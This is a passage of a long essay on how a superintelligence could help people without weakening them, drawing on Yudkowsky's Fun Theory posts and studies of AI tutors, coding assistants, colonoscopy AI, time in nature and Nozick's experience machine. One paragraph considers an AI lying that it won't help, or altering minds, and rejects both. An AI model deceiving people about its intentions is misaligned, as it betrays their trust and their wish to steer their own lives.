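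Her readers suggested compromises. One proposed letting people from our own time keep the tools they already have and earn only the new ones. Another suggested adapting the rules to each person, so that someone who cares only about playing the flute starts with a flute and earns everything else by playing it. The second is kinder than the original rules, but it conflicts with Yudkowsky's preference for rules that are the same for everyone.

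It seems better to drop the requirement that people understand all their tools. A violinist who can't make a violin still exercises a formidable skill of her own, and she would gain little by spending half her practice time on carpentry. The part of living by one's own strength worth defending is that she plays the violin herself and gets better at it over time, which limits the kind of help she should get.

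### Two ways that help can harm

In *Free to Optimize* (January 2009), Yudkowsky describes living by one's own strength as steering one's own future, imperfectly but with some grasp of how actions lead to consequences. A helper steers the same future in roughly the same direction. A human helper can't foresee everything and always leaves something for the other person to steer, but a superintelligence might leave nothing.

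The closest everyday parallel is the relation between parents and children, though parents can't predict the future or manipulate a child in fine detail. Some parents still help their children so much that the children never become strong. Yudkowsky's example is a child with a hundred-million-dollar trust fund, who still has things to do but may lack the motivation to do them. He thinks genes matter too, since not every such child ends up weak.

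He distinguishes two dangers:

- The help can be so strong that it removes the link between a good outcome and the person's own choices.
- The person can believe the help to be so reliable that she no longer feels any pressure to use her own strength.

Whether a person's effort affects the outcome is separate from whether she feels pressure to succeed. An heiress who opens a restaurant feels no pressure because she will be rich whatever happens, but her own decisions may still determine whether it succeeds. A student whose father has secretly bribed the examiner feels the usual pressure, but her answers don't affect her mark.

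### A million dollars

To explain the missing link, Yudkowsky imagines a very powerful AI that predicts how much money someone will make. If a woman would make $999,750 on her own and the AI wants her to have at least $1,000,000, it gives her $250 and leaves, and she earns the rest.

By one way of counting, she made 99.975% of the money herself. But if she had decided to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen this and given her the whole million, so she would have ended up with the same amount whatever she decided.

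Yudkowsky compares this AI with one that simply gives her $1,000,000 and lets her keep whatever she earns as well. Let *e* be her earnings and *g*(*e*) the gift she would receive if she earned that much. Her final wealth is *W*(*e*) = *e* + *g*(*e*). The two policies are then:

- Top-up: *g*(*e*) = max(0, 1,000,000 − *e*), so *W*(*e*) = max(*e*, 1,000,000).
- Flat gift: *g*(*e*) = 1,000,000, so *W*(*e*) = 1,000,000 + *e*.

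| | No effort (*e* = $0) | Full effort (*e* = $999,750) | Difference her effort makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-up: gift | $1,000,000 | $250 | |
| Top-up: final wealth | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Flat gift: gift | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | |
| Flat gift: final wealth | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $999,750 |

Suppose she works a little harder and earns one more dollar. Under the flat gift she is a dollar richer, but under the top-up the gift shrinks by a dollar and she gains nothing, as long as her earnings stay below a million. Her wealth is counterfactually dependent on her choices if different choices would have led to a different amount. By this test, it depends on them completely under the flat gift and not at all under the top-up.

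So the AI that hands over $250 interferes more with her life than the one that hands over a million. Yudkowsky accepts this odd result, saying that the more generous AI helped her more but "constrained your destiny less". Help can even strengthen the link between her effort and her wealth. If an AI matched every dollar she earned, her final wealth would be 2*e*, so each one would count twice. Living by one's own strength rules out steering the result, but a superintelligence can avoid that however generous it is.

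Economists have long worried about income top-ups, because a benefit that falls by a pound for every pound of wages gives people no financial reason to take a low-paid job. Many governments therefore let claimants keep part of what they earn.

The size of the guarantee also matters. Someone who could earn three million dollars would hardly notice a promise to top her up to one million, because she would still keep everything she earned above that. The promise makes the first woman's efforts irrelevant only because it is set just above the most she can earn. A superintelligence could therefore guarantee everyone food, shelter and medicine without controlling how their lives went, provided people cared about many things beyond the guarantee.

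### If the gift comes first

One could object that the woman's wealth still depends on her work under the top-up. The AI has given her $250 and gone away, so if she spends the year in bed, she will end it with $250 rather than a million.

The disagreement is about whether to hold the gift fixed. An extra dollar of earnings adds a dollar to her wealth if the gift stays at $250 whatever she does. If the gift changes with her earnings, the extra dollar adds 1 + *g*′(*e*), where *g*′(*e*) is the change in the gift per extra dollar earned. Under the top-up, the gift falls by a dollar for each extra dollar she earns, so her wealth changes by 1 − 1 = 0.

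Yudkowsky lets the gift change because of his view of Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle, a very reliable predictor lets you take either a closed box or both the box and a visible $1,000. It has already put $1 million in the box if it predicted that you would take only the box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Some people take both, reasoning that the contents can't change now. Yudkowsky would take only the closed box, because people who choose that way get the million. By the same reasoning, he thinks the AI would have given the woman $1 million instead of $250 if she were someone who would decide to stay in bed.

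One can see what is wrong with the top-up without solving Newcomb's problem. If the AI waits until the end of the year to make up the difference, it doesn't have to predict anything, and both sides should agree that her effort changes nothing. Most real top-ups work this way.

Determinism is no more of a problem here than in the running race. Yudkowsky points out that the woman is part of physics, so she can still determine the future even if physics determines it.

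### What the AI would have done otherwise

Suppose a different AI also gives the woman $1,000,000, but only because it has predicted her earnings and is aiming for her to end up with exactly $1,999,750. She receives the same money on the same day and does the same work, but the result no longer depends on her, because the AI would have given her the full $1,999,750 if it had predicted that she would earn nothing.

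This makes the value of her year seem to depend on how the AI reasons. One voice in Yudkowsky's post calls this "a bit scary", because a well-meaning AI would have to care about the outcome, its own actions and the algorithm it used to choose them. The other voice answers that this isn't like curing cancer, where only the result matters. If people don't want an outside agent to optimise them too hard, the AI should respect that preference, however awkward.

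A commenter gave a simpler reply, that the AI's reasoning matters only insofar as it affects what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less hard. In the notation above, people should care about the whole function *g*, not only the gift they receive. Two AIs with the same *g* leave the woman equally free, even if one makes elaborate forecasts and the other looks up the amount in a table. The AI that wanted her to have exactly $1,999,750 has a different *g*, 1,999,750 − *e*, so she can prefer one to the other, the flat gift or this one, without examining the AI's thoughts. Another commenter refined the test by asking whether the difference in outcomes would be in proportion to the difference in her actions.

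People often care about what could have happened, even when it didn't, so caring about gifts that nobody ever makes is less strange than it may seem. An election means little if the army would have overturned any other result, even if the soldiers never leave their barracks. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) that freedom and friendship also depend on what would happen in other circumstances. On his view, a servant whose kindly master never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

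A case where the AI never intervenes is harder for Yudkowsky. Suppose the woman earns exactly a million dollars while the AI stands ready to make up any shortfall. By the test of counterfactual dependence, her work made no difference to her wealth, even though she earned all of it herself.

Harry Frankfurt used cases like this in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). In one, a man decides for his own reasons to do something, while someone else stands ready to make him do it if he seems about to decide otherwise. Frankfurt thought the man was fully responsible for what he did, although he couldn't have done anything else. Likewise, the woman surely deserves all the credit for earning her million. On Hurka's account of achievement, this might well be a full achievement, since she reached her goal by her own plan rather than by luck.

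She lacked control over whether she became a millionaire. Control is different from credit, and Yudkowsky wants people to have both. If she didn't know about the AI, she seems to have lost little, and certainly less than someone who received the money without working. If she knew, she may well have wondered all year why she was bothering to work.

*Free to Optimize* proposes a form of help that avoids all this, which is to give the world better rules that are stable and understandable enough for people to plan around, as they plan around gravity or a legal precedent. Nobody prays for their aeroplane to be exempt from gravity, because everybody knows that gravity has no exceptions.

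### The pressure to try

The flat gift preserves the link between effort and outcome, but it might still remove the pressure to make an effort. Suppose the woman starts with $10,000 and every doubling of her wealth matters equally to her. Without help, earning $999,750 doubles her wealth between six and seven times. If somebody first gives her $1 million, the same earnings double it about once. Each dollar she earns still adds a dollar to her wealth, but her total earnings matter much less to her.

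Lottery winners give some idea of how people respond when they depend less on their own earnings. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, followed winners of Swedish lotteries and estimated that their annual earnings fell by roughly 1% of the prize. At that rate, someone who won a million dollars would earn about $10,000 a year less, which is far from giving up work. But a lottery prize can run out, while a superintelligence might promise to help with anything, forever. Nobody has studied people who were given such a promise and believed it.

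Since this danger depends on what people believe, the AI could try lying to them by saying it wouldn't help and then helping anyway when things got bad. Yudkowsky remarks that this didn't work very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the American central bank before and during the financial crisis of 2008. A superintelligence might lie more convincingly, but people want to steer their own lives, not merely to believe that they do, and a well-meaning AI would have to respect that. The AI could instead alter people so that they wouldn't relax when they expected help, but that would go against Yudkowsky's advice to change environments before minds.

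An honest AI could guarantee that nobody starves or dies of an infection, while making clear that it won't write anybody's novel unless they ask. A novelist would no longer feel pressure to earn her food, but she would still feel pressure from wanting the book to exist and knowing that it won't unless she writes it. The AI would have to leave the writing to her, but it could still have a thousand better novels in its memory. Psychologists have a theory about whether wanting the book is enough to make her write.

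### Autonomy without independence

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory holds that people have three basic psychological needs: competence (being able to use and extend their abilities), relatedness (close ties with others), and autonomy. In *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) distinguish autonomy from independence, which means not relying on others. People act autonomously when they endorse what they are doing and feel that they are doing it willingly.

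A person can depend on someone else and still act autonomously, as a patient does when she chooses a surgeon she trusts. A person can also be independent without wanting to be, like a teenager whose parents have thrown him out of the house. Alicorn is like the patient when she has a shop-bought flute, but on her savannah she would be more like the teenager.

Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues (2003) tested the distinction in *Differentiating autonomy from individualism and independence*. They asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States about various cultural practices and why people followed them. Those who followed the practices more willingly tended to report greater well-being, whether the practices emphasised the individual or the group. The questionnaire data were correlational, so happy people may simply endorse more of what they do. Still, the results do not suggest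 that people must be self-reliant to live well.

This weakens the case for making one's own bows and baskets, but not the case for getting stronger, since competence is one of the three needs. It also does little to answer Yudkowsky's point about steering, because Deci and Ryan study whether people feel willing and able, and the woman with the top-up could feel both all year if nobody had told her about the AI.

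The theory does have something to say about gifts. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments on whether rewards reduce people's interest in an activity. Typically a researcher paid some participants to do something enjoyable, such as a puzzle, and then observed whether they went on with it once the payment had stopped. When people expected a payment for doing or finishing the task, or for doing it well, they were less likely to continue. Payments that didn't depend on the task had no such effect. (Other psychologists dispute how general the effect is, and the experiments were mostly short.)

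If the same holds over a lifetime, the flat gift has the further advantage of not turning her work into something she does for a reward. The AI that matches every dollar would then look worse than it did earlier because, although it makes her efforts count for more, she might come to work mainly for the match.

### Tutors that give answers and tutors that give hints

Researchers have begun to test how help from AI affects people's skills, using systems much weaker than those of late 2026, let alone a superintelligence. But for a student, a chatbot that can do their homework is already a fairly good model of a machine that can do everything for everyone.

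*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest of these experiments. In the autumn of 2023, nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four sessions. One group had only their notes and textbooks. Another could use a chatbot based on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which would give them the answer if they asked. A third group used a version of the same chatbot instructed to give hints but not the answer. Then everyone took an exam on the same material without any help.

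During practice, students with the answer-giving chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only their books, and students with the hint-giving one scored 127% higher. In the exam, the students who had used the answer-giving chatbot scored 17% lower than the books-only group, and they didn't realise they had learned less. The students who had used the hint-giving chatbot did about as well as the books-only group.

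During practice, the answer-giving chatbot worked rather like the top-up. Students could get a reasonable score without thinking, so many of them didn't think, and they then had to take an exam without that help. The comparison between hints and answers is imperfect, though, because the researchers gave the hint-giving chatbot the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The other chatbot had to solve the problems itself and got only about half of them right, so its wrong answers may have caused some of the harm.

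Students who used the hints solved more than twice as much during practice as students with textbooks, but came out no better at mathematics. The hints did not make students weaker, but this falls short of Yudkowsky's aim that people become stronger.

Other experiments have been more encouraging. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor, also based on GPT-4, on 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student studied one topic at home with the tutor and another in a well-taught class. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and reported feeling more engaged and motivated. The researchers had told the tutor to go one step at a time and not to reveal a full solution at once.

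*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* is evidence against a rule that machines should never give students the answer. In that study, 274 people worked on problems from four areas of mathematics, with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors or no help. The help included worked solutions, which contain the answer. People with ChatGPT's help had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without any, and this was the only statistically significant improvement over no help. The human tutors' help produced somewhat smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could have been chance.

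A worked solution can teach people because they still have to understand it before they can solve the next problem, but it harms them when they can use it to avoid solving anything. The mathematician could read the machine's proof of one theorem to prepare for another. Go professionals did something similar when they studied AlphaGo's games and then played better against each other.

*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI mentoring for poorer students, reaches a similar view. The mentor wasn't allowed to answer for the students and concentrated on strategy and reflection. On this evidence, AI can support students' ability to manage their own learning, and the design of the help may matter more than the choice of model. The study recommends longer follow-up before anyone relies on this. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated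 human–AI collaboration* advises primary-school teachers to direct conversations with chatbots towards reasoning instead of finding answers. It warns that young children may be especially bad at judging what a chatbot tells them.

Better models might change all of these results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used different versions of ChatGPT, possibly because ordinary coursework seldom required the stronger one. This is only weak evidence about how a superintelligence would affect learning. GPT-4 was often wrong, so students had some reason to check its work, which they would not have with a machine that is never wrong. But such a machine could also be a better tutor than any student has ever had.

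### Programmers who didn't read the code

Adults at work have less reason to learn than students do, since nobody is going to examine them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, research done with the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how this affects programmers. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant, based on the 2024 model GPT-4o, that could write the code for them. Everyone then took a quiz on the library.

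The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The largest difference was on questions about finding mistakes in code. People who worked without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

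The averages don't show how widely scores varied among the assistant's users. Those who left the coding to it, or kept asking it to fix their errors, scored below 40%. Those who asked it to explain the ideas, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the code, scored 65% or more. The groups were small and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions. But the result fits Yudkowsky's phrase about tools people understand how to build, since two programmers could finish with the same working program and only one of them understand why it worked.

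### Motivation after the help stops

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied both motivation and performance in four online experiments with 3,562 participants, reported in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. Participants did a short professional task, such as writing an email or a performance review, with or without ChatGPT, and then did a different task by themselves.

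People produced better work with ChatGPT, but they did no better on the task that followed. When they switched to working alone, they also felt less intrinsic motivation and more boredom. In a summary for *Harvard Business Review*, the researchers reported that motivation fell by an average of 11% and boredom rose by an average of 20%. People who had worked alone throughout didn't show the same pattern.

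They also felt more in control when they went back to working alone, but they enjoyed themselves less, which is some evidence that control isn't enough to make people want to work. The most likely explanation is contrast, since writing an email seems dull just after a machine has written one for you in seconds. The experiments don't show how long the feeling lasts. The tasks were also office chores, and under fun theory it would be good for machines to take those over. Testing the theory would require knowing whether people lose interest in things they love, and the Harvard students' enthusiasm for physics suggests that they don't always.

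### Skills that fade

Experienced people can lose strength too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four centres in Poland who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, small growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres began using AI in some examinations to point out possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before this change with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after.

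If the AI caused this, highly experienced specialists had become noticeably worse at working alone within a few months. But the study was observational, and the centres performed many more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more hurried and the patients may have differed. Even when the doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, fewer than they had found alone before it was introduced. That would be surprising if loss of skill were the only cause, because trials have usually found that this kind of AI increases detection. Researchers would need to randomise which doctors used AI, and follow them for longer, to find out how much skill they lost.

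Even if the loss is real, it doesn't give a superintelligence a reason to leave colonoscopy to humans. Patients want their growths found, so if a machine can reliably find more of them than any doctor, Yudkowsky's advice about the cancer cure applies, and the doctor's pride in her skill has to come second. Until then, patients have their own reason to want doctors to keep up their skills. Afterward, a doctor who misses using her skill could practice on recorded examinations, where mistakes hurt nobody, though she might find this a poor substitute.

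In nearly all of these studies, people had some reason to be able to work without the machine. The Turkish students had an exam to sit, a Polish doctor might find the AI switched off, and Go professionals still have to play without a program. Such occasions keep people under pressure to learn, and a superintelligence that was always available and never failed would remove most of them. People could still arrange tests for themselves, as a violinist does when she promises to give a concert. She would then have a reason to practise, and the superintelligence would only have to let her play badly if she hadn't practised.

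## Sensory richness and a world that engages the body

In *Sensual Experience* (December 2008), Yudkowsky argues that a programmer who hardly moves anything but her fingers as she works is missing something. She may work as hard and improve as fast as a violinist practising for a concert, but the violinist also uses her arms, her ears and her sense of balance.

He begins with a computer game in which a tiger chases you while you press the W key to run. He compares this with running from a tiger on your own legs, gasping for breath, with the sun on your shoulders and grass brushing your shins. He thinks the second chase is better because it uses more of the body and brain, not because the real world has some mysterious quality, since a computer screen is as real as a tiger. Movement fills the runner's whole field of vision, while the player sees it only on a flat rectangle. The player's inner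 ear registers that he is sitting still, and his skin and muscles have almost nothing to do.

Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of office work. People have long complained that humans evolved to hunt and gather rather than sit at desks, and he looks to the brain for the cause of that alienation. Humans have large brain areas for movement, touch and space, but none for code, so they have to understand it with more abstract abilities. He knows the joy of getting a program right on the dozenth try and doubts that an average moment on a motorcycle feels better, but he writes that when he wins, "there's no wind on my face".

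Using more of the brain may not make an experience better. A crowded train in August engages nearly all the senses, but most people find it unpleasant. One commenter argued that fun doesn't depend on complexity, because people evolved to enjoy whatever raised their status. Another said that programming is more engaging than mathematics because the computer responds to each attempt. This kind of engagement involves the body very little. Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible if it means only that a life with nothing for the body to do would lack something most people value, however challenging it was.

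### Changing the surroundings or changing the brain

*31 Laws of Fun* gives two remedies. One is to make the world more like the savanna where humans evolved than like "a windowless office". The other is to change people's brains and bodies until different surroundings engage them fully. Yudkowsky advises novelists to focus on the surroundings, but *Sensual Experience* is mostly about the brain. He imagines new senses, new limbs, and new brain areas to handle both, which could make programming as physical as riding a motorcycle.

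He gives an early example of what this might be like. Researchers connected a computer cursor to the brain of a patient who could move only his eyes. At first the man tried to move his paralysed arm and watched the cursor jerk about. After he had practised for a while, they asked him what it felt like, and he said it didn't feel like anything; he just moved the cursor, as he would once have moved a finger.

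Yudkowsky warns against adding senses lightly, because they can make a task absorbing even when it isn't worth doing. Taste once helped people learn what to eat, but manufacturers now use it to sell snacks. He guesses that somebody has eaten 162,329 potato chips, the same as the number of table legs Peer carved in Egan's novel. If a machine made programming as hard to stop as eating potato chips, people might write the same program 162,329 times.

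Both remedies give a superintelligence more to do. Changing the surroundings would mean building workshops, gardens and cities that suit human bodies. Changing the brain would require a machine "smart enough to rewrite human brains without breaking them", in Yudkowsky's words, and it could not do this if it left neuroscience unsolved. Sensory richness also doesn't require a superintelligence to withhold answers or stop steering results, since settling Goldbach's conjecture, for example, would not change how a pine forest smells.

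People used to feel wind and mud because they had to work outdoors. Farmers didn't go into the fields for the sensory experience, and when machines took over the harvest, many of their children ended up in offices. A superintelligence that did all the remaining physical work might unintentionally leave people indoors. This danger is real, but it would come from a lack of good reasons to go out, and the superintelligence could supply some by building places people want to visit. It is less clear what it should do when the activity itself is the source of the sensory richness.

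### A fish stew

Suppose a man cooks a fish stew every Sunday, and a machine can make one that tastes exactly the same. The machine might help him in several ways:

| | Taste of the stew | Smells and sounds of cooking | Work for his hands | A result that depends on him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine delivers the stew | Yes | No | No | No |
| The machine cooks in his kitchen while he watches | Yes | Yes | No | No |
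| He cooks and the machine secretly corrects his mistakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| He cooks by himself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The only restraint that sensory richness can require of a superintelligence is leaving physical tasks to people who enjoy doing them with their own bodies. For example, someone who likes the weight of the knife and the heat of the pan needs to do the chopping and stirring himself. If he cared only about eating, the superintelligence could cook for him. Even when it leaves the cooking to him, it can still know the perfect recipe and cook for the rest of the street.

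The last two rows give him the same sensations. If he adds too much salt and the machine secretly removes it, the stew tastes just as it would have if he had seasoned it properly, but he loses the true effort and true victory that Yudkowsky wants from a challenge. So sensory richness is not the reason to leave his salt uncorrected. Nor is it a reason for him to make his own knife, which might be part of living by one's own strength but wouldn't improve the stew.

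He may not care about the difference. Someone who cooks to relax might be delighted that his stews never fail, in which case the machine could correct them openly.

### Time in nature

The savanna remedy implies that people should feel better when they spend time in natural surroundings. *Spending at least 120 minutes a week in nature* (White, Alcock and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 19,806 adults from a national survey in England. In home interviews, people reported how often they had visited parks, woods, beaches or countryside in the past week, and how long one randomly chosen visit had lasted. The researchers multiplied the two to estimate each person's weekly time in nature, then compared this estimate with people's ratings of their own health and life satisfaction.

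Among those who had spent two to three hours in nature, 82% reported good health, compared with 68% of those who had spent none. High life satisfaction (at least 8 out of 10) was also more common, at 64% compared with 56%. After the researchers adjusted for age, exercise, occupation, neighbourhood and other differences, the odds of good health were 1.59 times as high for the two-to-three-hour group, and the odds of high satisfaction were 1.23 times as high. People who had spent less than two hours did not differ significantly from those who had spent none, and the benefits seemed to level off after about 200 to 300 minutes.

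The two-hour threshold may be partly an artefact of how people report time. Most answers clustered around whole hours, and 78% of the people in the two-to-three-hour group had a total of exactly 120 minutes. White and colleagues call the threshold tentative. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Nature Exposure Dose*, which concerns adults with mental illness, reports no consensus on how much time in nature people need.

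A larger problem is that people were surveyed only once, so the data can't show whether time in nature came before better health and satisfaction or after. Healthy, cheerful people may go out more. The pattern also held among people with a long-term illness or disability, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the researchers say they can't rule it out. Before any adjustment, time in nature explained only about 1% of the variation in health or satisfaction. The survey also didn't measure sensory richness. It left out people's own gardens and ordinary shopping trips, so someone digging in their garden or choosing fish at a noisy market could count as having had no contact with nature.

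The most useful finding for a superintelligence may be that 59% of the sample had made no such visit that week. Most English people have a park or some countryside within reach, so providing pleasant surroundings is not enough to get people into them. Some of those who stayed away were presumably ill or busy, and a superintelligence could help with both. Others may have preferred to stay at home, and a well-meaning superintelligence would have to accept that.

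Studies that compare groups doing different activities can test causes more directly. *Effects of green exercise on mental health* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combined 51 studies of exercise in natural settings. People who exercised among greenery had well-being 0.46 standard deviations higher than people who didn't exercise, a moderate difference. But the difference might be due to the exercise rather than the greenery.

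*Effects of green exercise on mental health in older adults* (2026) also found that exercise in natural settings improved mental health by 0.79 standard deviations more than indoor exercise and 0.70 more than exercise in towns, but only 0.48 more than being on a waiting list. The waiting-list difference is probably smaller because the comparisons drew on different studies, not because indoor exercise is worse for older people than waiting to start. Results also varied widely among the waiting-list studies. Natural surroundings probably do help, but the exact size of the effect is unreliable. Some of the benefit may also come from participants' expectations, since they know whether they are in a wood or a gym.

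### Whether the surroundings must be real

If sensory richness depends on how much of the brain an experience uses, a good enough simulation should be as rich as a real forest. Yudkowsky accepts this and says only that the technology isn't that good yet.

Existing simulations of nature may already have some effect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of EEG, fMRI, and fNIRS Studies* (2026) pooled nine controlled studies, some of real nature and some of virtual nature, and found that emotional well-being improved by 0.30 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The average doesn't show whether virtual nature works as well as real nature. *Nature exposure reduces self-reported pain* (2026) found that contact with nature reduced pain by about one point on a ten-point scale, though smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Interactive exposure did not work significantly better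 than non-interactive exposure, which is mildly surprising if a tiger is better than a picture because it offers more ways to interact. But relieving pain is only a small part of living well.

Yudkowsky does worry about very good simulations. *31 Laws of Fun* lists a completely realistic virtual world, along with very addictive drugs, among temptations so dangerous that one moment of weakness could ruin a life. It suggests that the more dangerous an option is, the harder it needs to be to unlock. A superintelligence might therefore have to make such worlds difficult to enter, but it would do so to protect people from temptation, not because the simulated forests would offer too little sensation.

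A more basic objection to living in a simulation comes from Nozick's experience machine, which Hurka uses to defend the value of achievement. Its users float in a tank, wired to electrodes, and might feel that they are writing a great novel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes a version from 1989 in which people enter for life and forget having done so. Everybody else can have a machine too, so nobody needs to stay outside to help. If a good life depended only on how it felt, people should agree to enter. Nozick expected them to refuse, and took this as evidence that they value contact with reality for its own sake.

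### Why people refuse

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's case to 79 students, and 84% preferred reality to the machine. But about a third of them gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as fear that the machine would break down.

Felipe De Brigard proposed another explanation in 2010, that people are attached to whatever life they already have. He asked American undergraduates to imagine learning that their lives so far had been a simulation, and to choose whether to leave it. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that 87% would stay if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% would stay if they were really millionaires in Monaco. The encyclopedia cites only the 13% who chose reality in the prison version, which exaggerates the effect, since few people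 would choose a prison however much they valued reality. The Monaco result is better evidence, because if most people greatly valued reality for its own sake, far more than half should have chosen to be real millionaires.

Being attached to one's present life can be rational, because someone who leaves a simulation may lose everyone she knows. *Experience machine experiments*, a later survey by Weijers, discusses the suggestion that people want to keep their existing relationships.

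Weijers tried to remove the attachment by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. When asked which life would be best for Boris, 54.5% of students chose the machine. Rowland objected that the two lives weren't equally happy, so people could value reality and still think Boris should give it up for much more pleasure. When he told 81 people recruited online that Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 chose reality.

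The encyclopedia calls this study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. The participants also split nine to one, whereas people with no preference should have split fairly evenly.

Rowland's result shows less about how much people value reality. Someone should refuse the machine if they value a real life more than the extra happiness the machine offers. Rowland's machine offered no extra happiness, so choosing reality shows only that people place some value on it. Weijers's machine offered much more happiness, and slightly more than half chose it. Together, the experiments suggest that most people value reality to some extent but many would trade it for a much happier life. Nozick's argument still counts against the view that only feelings matter,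 but it doesn't show that a simulated life can't be good. De Brigard goes further in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), which points to people who find meaning in Second Life, an online virtual world.

### What a virtual forest could keep

Users of Nozick's experience machine lose their real surroundings and, as Hurka points out, also achieve nothing. But if two friends climb a cliff they know is virtual, using their own skill and able to fall off, their effort and victory are real. A superintelligence could build the cliff in any amount of detail, but it would have to let the friends succeed or fail by their own climbing.

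The experiments provide little evidence on whether people mainly object to false surroundings or to not really acting. In an earlier version of the Boris case, Weijers told students that people in the machine still made their own decisions, and 60% chose the machine for Boris. In the later version, people in the machine only felt as though they made their own decisions, and 54.5% chose it. The difference is in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance.

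Another experiment suggests that people care about perceiving the real world. According to the encyclopedia, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful but leaves their perception of the world alone. The share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%, though part of the rise may be because a pill is more familiar than a tank with electrodes. New senses for perceiving the real world might therefore appeal to more people than a perfect imitation of it.

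The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think another reason people prefer the real life in cases like Rowland's is that it contributes something to the world. They regard this as a moral consideration that distorts judgements about what is good for Boris. But contributing something may also be part of what people want for themselves. A novelist in Nozick's tank could spend forty years believing that her books had comforted thousands of readers when nobody had read them.

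## The wish to be needed

A novelist outside Nozick's experience machine could have thousands of real readers and still doubt that she had done anything for them. Her work might be difficult and entirely her own, and she might get better at it every year. But if a superintelligence could have given each reader a better book the same evening, they would have found their comfort without her.

Some people badly want their work to make a difference that nobody else would have made. This wish is the best support for the strong conclusion, because games can't satisfy it. A game's purpose is artificial, so nobody else would be worse off if its players didn't play. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, uses the word "post-instrumentality" for a condition in which human efforts are "not needed for any practical purpose". In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he compares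 practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. Many people take pride in earning their family's living, or at least think their family is better off for having them around, and he wonders what would give their lives shape if that were no longer true.

One can measure how much a person is needed as *V*₁ − *V*₀, where *V*₁ is how well things go for others if she does the work and *V*₀ is how well they go if she doesn't, including whatever anyone else would do in her place. If a doctor in a remote village treats a patient nobody else could have reached, the difference may be a life. If a machine would otherwise treat the same patient equally well, *V*₀ rises to *V*₁ and the difference is zero.

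Being needed is harder to protect than the link between effort and outcome. The AI that handed out a million dollars could restore that link by no longer adjusting its gift to what the woman earned, and the gift could still be as large as it liked. The doctor is no longer needed because the machine takes care of her patients. To make her needed again, it would have to be willing to leave them untreated if she stayed at home.

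### The achievement gap

Being needed differs from achieving something. A man with a rare blood type may save a stranger by lying on a couch for ten minutes, and a chess champion may achieve a great deal that nobody needed. At work the two usually go together. Danaher and another philosopher, Sven Nyholm, argue that automation will open "achievement gaps" there. When a machine does something good, it can be unclear whether any person deserves praise, just as it can be unclear whom to blame when a machine does harm.

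They judge an achievement by the value of what it produces, how far the person, rather than luck, caused it, how much effort and time it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. Automation mainly threatens the first three. A warehouse worker who follows a route chosen by an algorithm may walk as far as ever, but she no longer plans the route. Somebody who used to build cars and now repairs the robots that build them contributes less directly to the finished car.

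*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to the two philosophers, accepts that automation threatens meaningful work but finds the talk of gaps much less worrying, because that talk rests on several conceptual ambiguities. A gap in a particular job is different from a loss of achievement overall. If a machine takes over the dull half of a job, the person doing it may achieve more with the other half. But this is reassuring only if there is valuable work that machines can't do, and a superintelligence might leave none.

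Games could fill much of the gap even then, but playing them wouldn't give other people anything they would otherwise lack. A commenter on *High Challenge* proposed getting around this with a virtual world whose quests and puzzles came from real work that robots needed to do. That might make a tedious job more fun today, but a superintelligence wouldn't need the players' help.

### Whether meaning requires need

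The philosopher Susan Wolf argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007) that a life has meaning when a person loves things worth loving and can do something for or with them. Her test case is Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a stone uphill forever. The philosopher Richard Taylor had imagined the gods taking pity on Sisyphus and giving him a drug that made stone-rolling his greatest joy. Wolf thinks his life would still lack something, because nothing ever comes of the work.

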